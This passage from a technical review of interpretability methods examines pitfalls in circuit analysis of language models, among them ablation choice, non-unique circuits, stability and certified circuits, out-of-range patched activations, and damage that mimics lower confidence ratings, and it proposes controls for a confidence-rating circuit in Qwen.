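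Zhao and colleagues report a faithfulness of over 85%, but the values they swapped between runs left intact everything the two runs share, including whatever detects that the prompt asks for a number. The score therefore covers only how the circuit responds to a change of answer in a model already set to write a rating. If they had used zeros instead of swapped values, the circuit would have had to do much more, and its score could be far lower without contradicting the original result.

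Shared benchmarks remove some of this freedom. In the BlackboxNLP 2025 competition, all entrants used the same tasks, alternative inputs and scoring rules, so no method could benefit from a gentler ablation. However, the tasks don't include confidence ratings, and a common rule that makes scores comparable may not suit a particular question.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Several circuits in the same network can each have a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of this network computed the function without error on their own, and a single part often allowed several interpretations of what its neurons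 do. They also tested two different algorithms for the function by swapping activations between inputs, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

Nobody can test every circuit in Qwen, but a network with billions of parameters has more room for alternative circuits than a small one. The usual sign of alternatives is that two searches return different components with similar scores. As described earlier, circuits changed considerably when researchers resampled the prompts or switched to another way of estimating effects. A direct check is to exclude the first circuit and search again. If a second circuit recovers the rating equally well, the first is only one way of reproducing the behaviour and can't count as *the* mechanism. Finding one such circuit may still be enough for someone who only wants to lower the ratings.

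Two methods from 2026 keep only what survives repeated searches. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, deals with the choice of how much of an attribution graph to prune. He prunes one graph under several settings and gives each connection *e* a stability score:

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings under which } e \text{ survives}}{\text{number of settings}}$$

The circuit consists of the connections with a score of 1, meaning those that appear under every setting. If each setting were simply stricter than the last, these would just be the connections found under the strictest one. Some of Parekh's settings therefore combine strict limits on features with loose limits on connections, and others do the reverse.

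In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the stable circuits were about one-fortieth the size of the graph that combined all the pruned graphs. Copying their features from a prompt with a different answer moved the output 57% as far as copying every feature in the combined graph. Copying the same number of random features moved it 20% as far. But stability was a weak guide to the importance of a single connection, since the rank correlation between the stability score and the estimated effect of ablation was 0.29. All the prompts were short and factual.

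Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, vary the data instead. They delete each example with probability *p*, search for the circuit in what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays only if the searches include it with a probability above a threshold *τ*. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the decision about such a component would remain the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples:

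$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

With *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the guarantee covers a single changed example. Higher deletion rates extend it to more changed examples, up to 59 in the tests, but leave less data for each search.

For GPT-2 small, they started from the same integrated-gradients method that Zhao and colleagues used. On the John and Mary sentences, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 13% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit. On a task about comparing years, it needed 1% instead of 4%. On new kinds of prompts for a harder version of the name task, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. They haven't yet tested larger language models.

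Neither method can remove an error that all the searches share. For example, Llama's MLP 0 scored high on every dataset but had no effect when swapped at the last position, and it would probably survive any amount of repruning and resampling. The certificate also covers only a few changed examples. It would not cover the cases Zhao and colleagues set aside, in which the true answer raised the rating, because those would amount to a different dataset.

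### Activations outside the normal range

Patching can create an internal state that no prompt would produce. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, and two prompts have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the first prompt to the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping coordinates will eventually move activations outside almost any shape, except a box aligned with the axes. Its measurements on real models also show that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and patching along an average difference, move activations away from their natural distribution.

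A patch that creates unnatural activations can activate dormant pathways, as in the subspace illusion, and can have side effects that appear only on untested inputs. As a partial remedy, the paper adds a penalty for unnatural activations to distributed alignment search. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty kept patched activations closer to normal without reducing the intervention's accuracy.

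A large effect from an activation far outside the usual range should make one suspicious. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, automates the check. It records the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of each component's normal activations and computes the distance of a patched activation *a*:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

By default it flags distances above 2. That limit makes sense for a single number, but the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Qwen2.5-3B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so an ordinary activation would have a distance of about 45, and a limit of 2 would flag nearly everything. It is safer to compute the distances for ordinary prompts that weren't used to estimate *μ* and *Σ*, and flag patches whose distances exceed almost all of those.

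A vector copied whole from another prompt, as in the swaps at Gemma's newline, passes this test where it is inserted. But the combination of a newline from one question with the answer tokens of another may be unnatural, and this would show up only in later layers that bring the two together. One therefore has to measure the distance in those layers too.

### A traced place may be a poor place to edit

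The layer where a trace locates a behaviour may not be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to MLPs in the middle layers and successfully edited facts there. But in 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with the success of edits in different layers and found almost no relationship. Edits could work well even in layers where tracing had found little.

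A trace shows where the information that distinguishes two prompts normally passes. An edit adds new information, and it works anywhere later layers will pick that information up, including places that normally play no part, so a successful edit is weak evidence that a trace is correct. To show that where they made their calibration edits mattered, Zhao and colleagues would have to make equally large edits to ten other late components and get a worse result.

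Better tracing methods may eventually predict where edits work. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) proposes that components carrying task-specific content are natural targets for editing, but it tested pruning instead. GPT-2 small kept 70% accuracy on factual prompts with only the two layers that the paper's method ranked highest out of 24 attention and MLP layers, compared with 57% for the two that ablation ranked highest.

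### Damage that looks like doubt

A further problem, specific to confidence, is that damage to a model can easily look like a loss of confidence. If an ablation makes a model name the wrong capital of France, nobody will mistake the error for doubt. But if the damaged model wrote ratings at random between 0 and 99, they would average 49.5, so a rating of 90 would fall by about 40 points on average. Logits have a similar bias. The top token leads because most contributions favour it over the others, so removing a contribution at random is more likely to narrow its lead than to widen it.

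This tendency has exceptions. Rushing and Nanda showed that an ablation can also enlarge the remaining logits, which makes the prediction sharper. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer with average embeddings, Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class instead of the middle. Researchers therefore have to measure how damage affects ratings in the model they are studying.

Damage may also affect some questions more than others. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured how strongly they had to steer a model before its answer changed. They added a vector at the final prompt token in each of the last ten layers, along the direction for the word that these layers most often seemed about to produce. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers changed when the added vector was on average 4.7% as long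 as the residual stream vector, while its right answers changed at 15.1%. Right answers were more resistant in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but the AUROC for detecting errors this way was only 0.56 to 0.75.

An intervention of fixed strength may disturb shaky answers more than firm ones, and this alone could make a component look specialised in uncertain questions. Komanduri and colleagues steered along meaningful directions and measured changes of answer, so random damage may not have the same effect on confidence ratings. A simple precaution is to compare the component with random components separately on questions with high and low confidence ratings.

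Guo and colleagues offer a more general way to separate a component's content from its importance to the model as a whole. They replace its output once with the output from a similar prompt and once with zeros. For each replacement they compute

$$ST = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y')^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}$$

where *Y* and *Y′* are the logit difference before and after. If *δ* is positive, wrong content does more harm than no content, so the component probably carries something specific to the prompt. If *δ* is negative, the model mainly suffers from the component's absence. Two unrelated prompts would give an *ST* of 1, so a higher value means that one patch changed the output more than exchanging the entire prompt typically would. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign of out-of-range activations.

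In GPT-2 small, the first MLP ranked first for factual recall, whereas three standard methods had ranked it between 9th and 13th. Swapping it had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing it. Swaps between prompts that asked for the same kind of fact, such as citizenship, did much less harm, so the layer seems to carry information about the kind of fact requested. On the sentences about John and Mary, *δ* for the same layer was negative.

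The method needs two changes before it can be used for confidence. It chooses donor prompts whose output is close to the original's, which here would mean donors with nearly the same confidence. It also squares the changes, so a patch that raises every rating gets the same score as one that lowers every rating. The following controls keep the direction and use the donor's confidence deliberately:

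| Control | Expected if the patch only does damage | Expected if it changes confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same patch at a neighbouring position | Similar disruption | Little or no effect |
| A donor with the same confidence | As large a shift as with a different donor | A smaller shift |
| Pushes in both directions on the same questions | The same shift both times | Opposite shifts |
| An unrelated task | Worse performance there too | Little or no change |

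Steering at a neighbouring position is the easiest control but also the weakest. Steering just after Gemma's newline had no effect, so a push of that size doesn't disrupt the model at every position. But later layers may read very little from that token, in which case damage there would go undetected. If as much happens at newlines as Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest, damage to one could matter more than damage to its neighbour.

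Using a donor question with the same confidence as the original avoids this difficulty because the patch stays in the same place. Suppose patching in the newline from a low-confidence question lowers a rating from 90 to 50, and patching in one from another high-confidence question lowers it to 72. Then a newline from any other question lowers the rating by 18 points, and only the remaining 22 points of the first drop depend on the donor's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues included this comparison in their swaps at the newline.

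Shifts in both directions are evidence of control over confidence only if they occur on the same questions. Damage that pulls every rating towards the middle can look like control because it lowers high ratings and raises low ones. Steering at Gemma's newline meets this standard, but an ablation can't because it has no opposite intervention to test on the same questions.

For the unrelated task, one could ask Qwen to copy a two-digit number from the prompt and apply the same patch at the last position. If the patch turns a copied 90 into 40, the component helps to write numbers in general and isn't specific to confidence. This is worth testing because Li and Subramani found overlap between circuits for different tasks. Zhao and colleagues didn't ablate their circuit during another task, so they can't rule out that some of Qwen's late MLPs would lower any high number the model was about to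 write.
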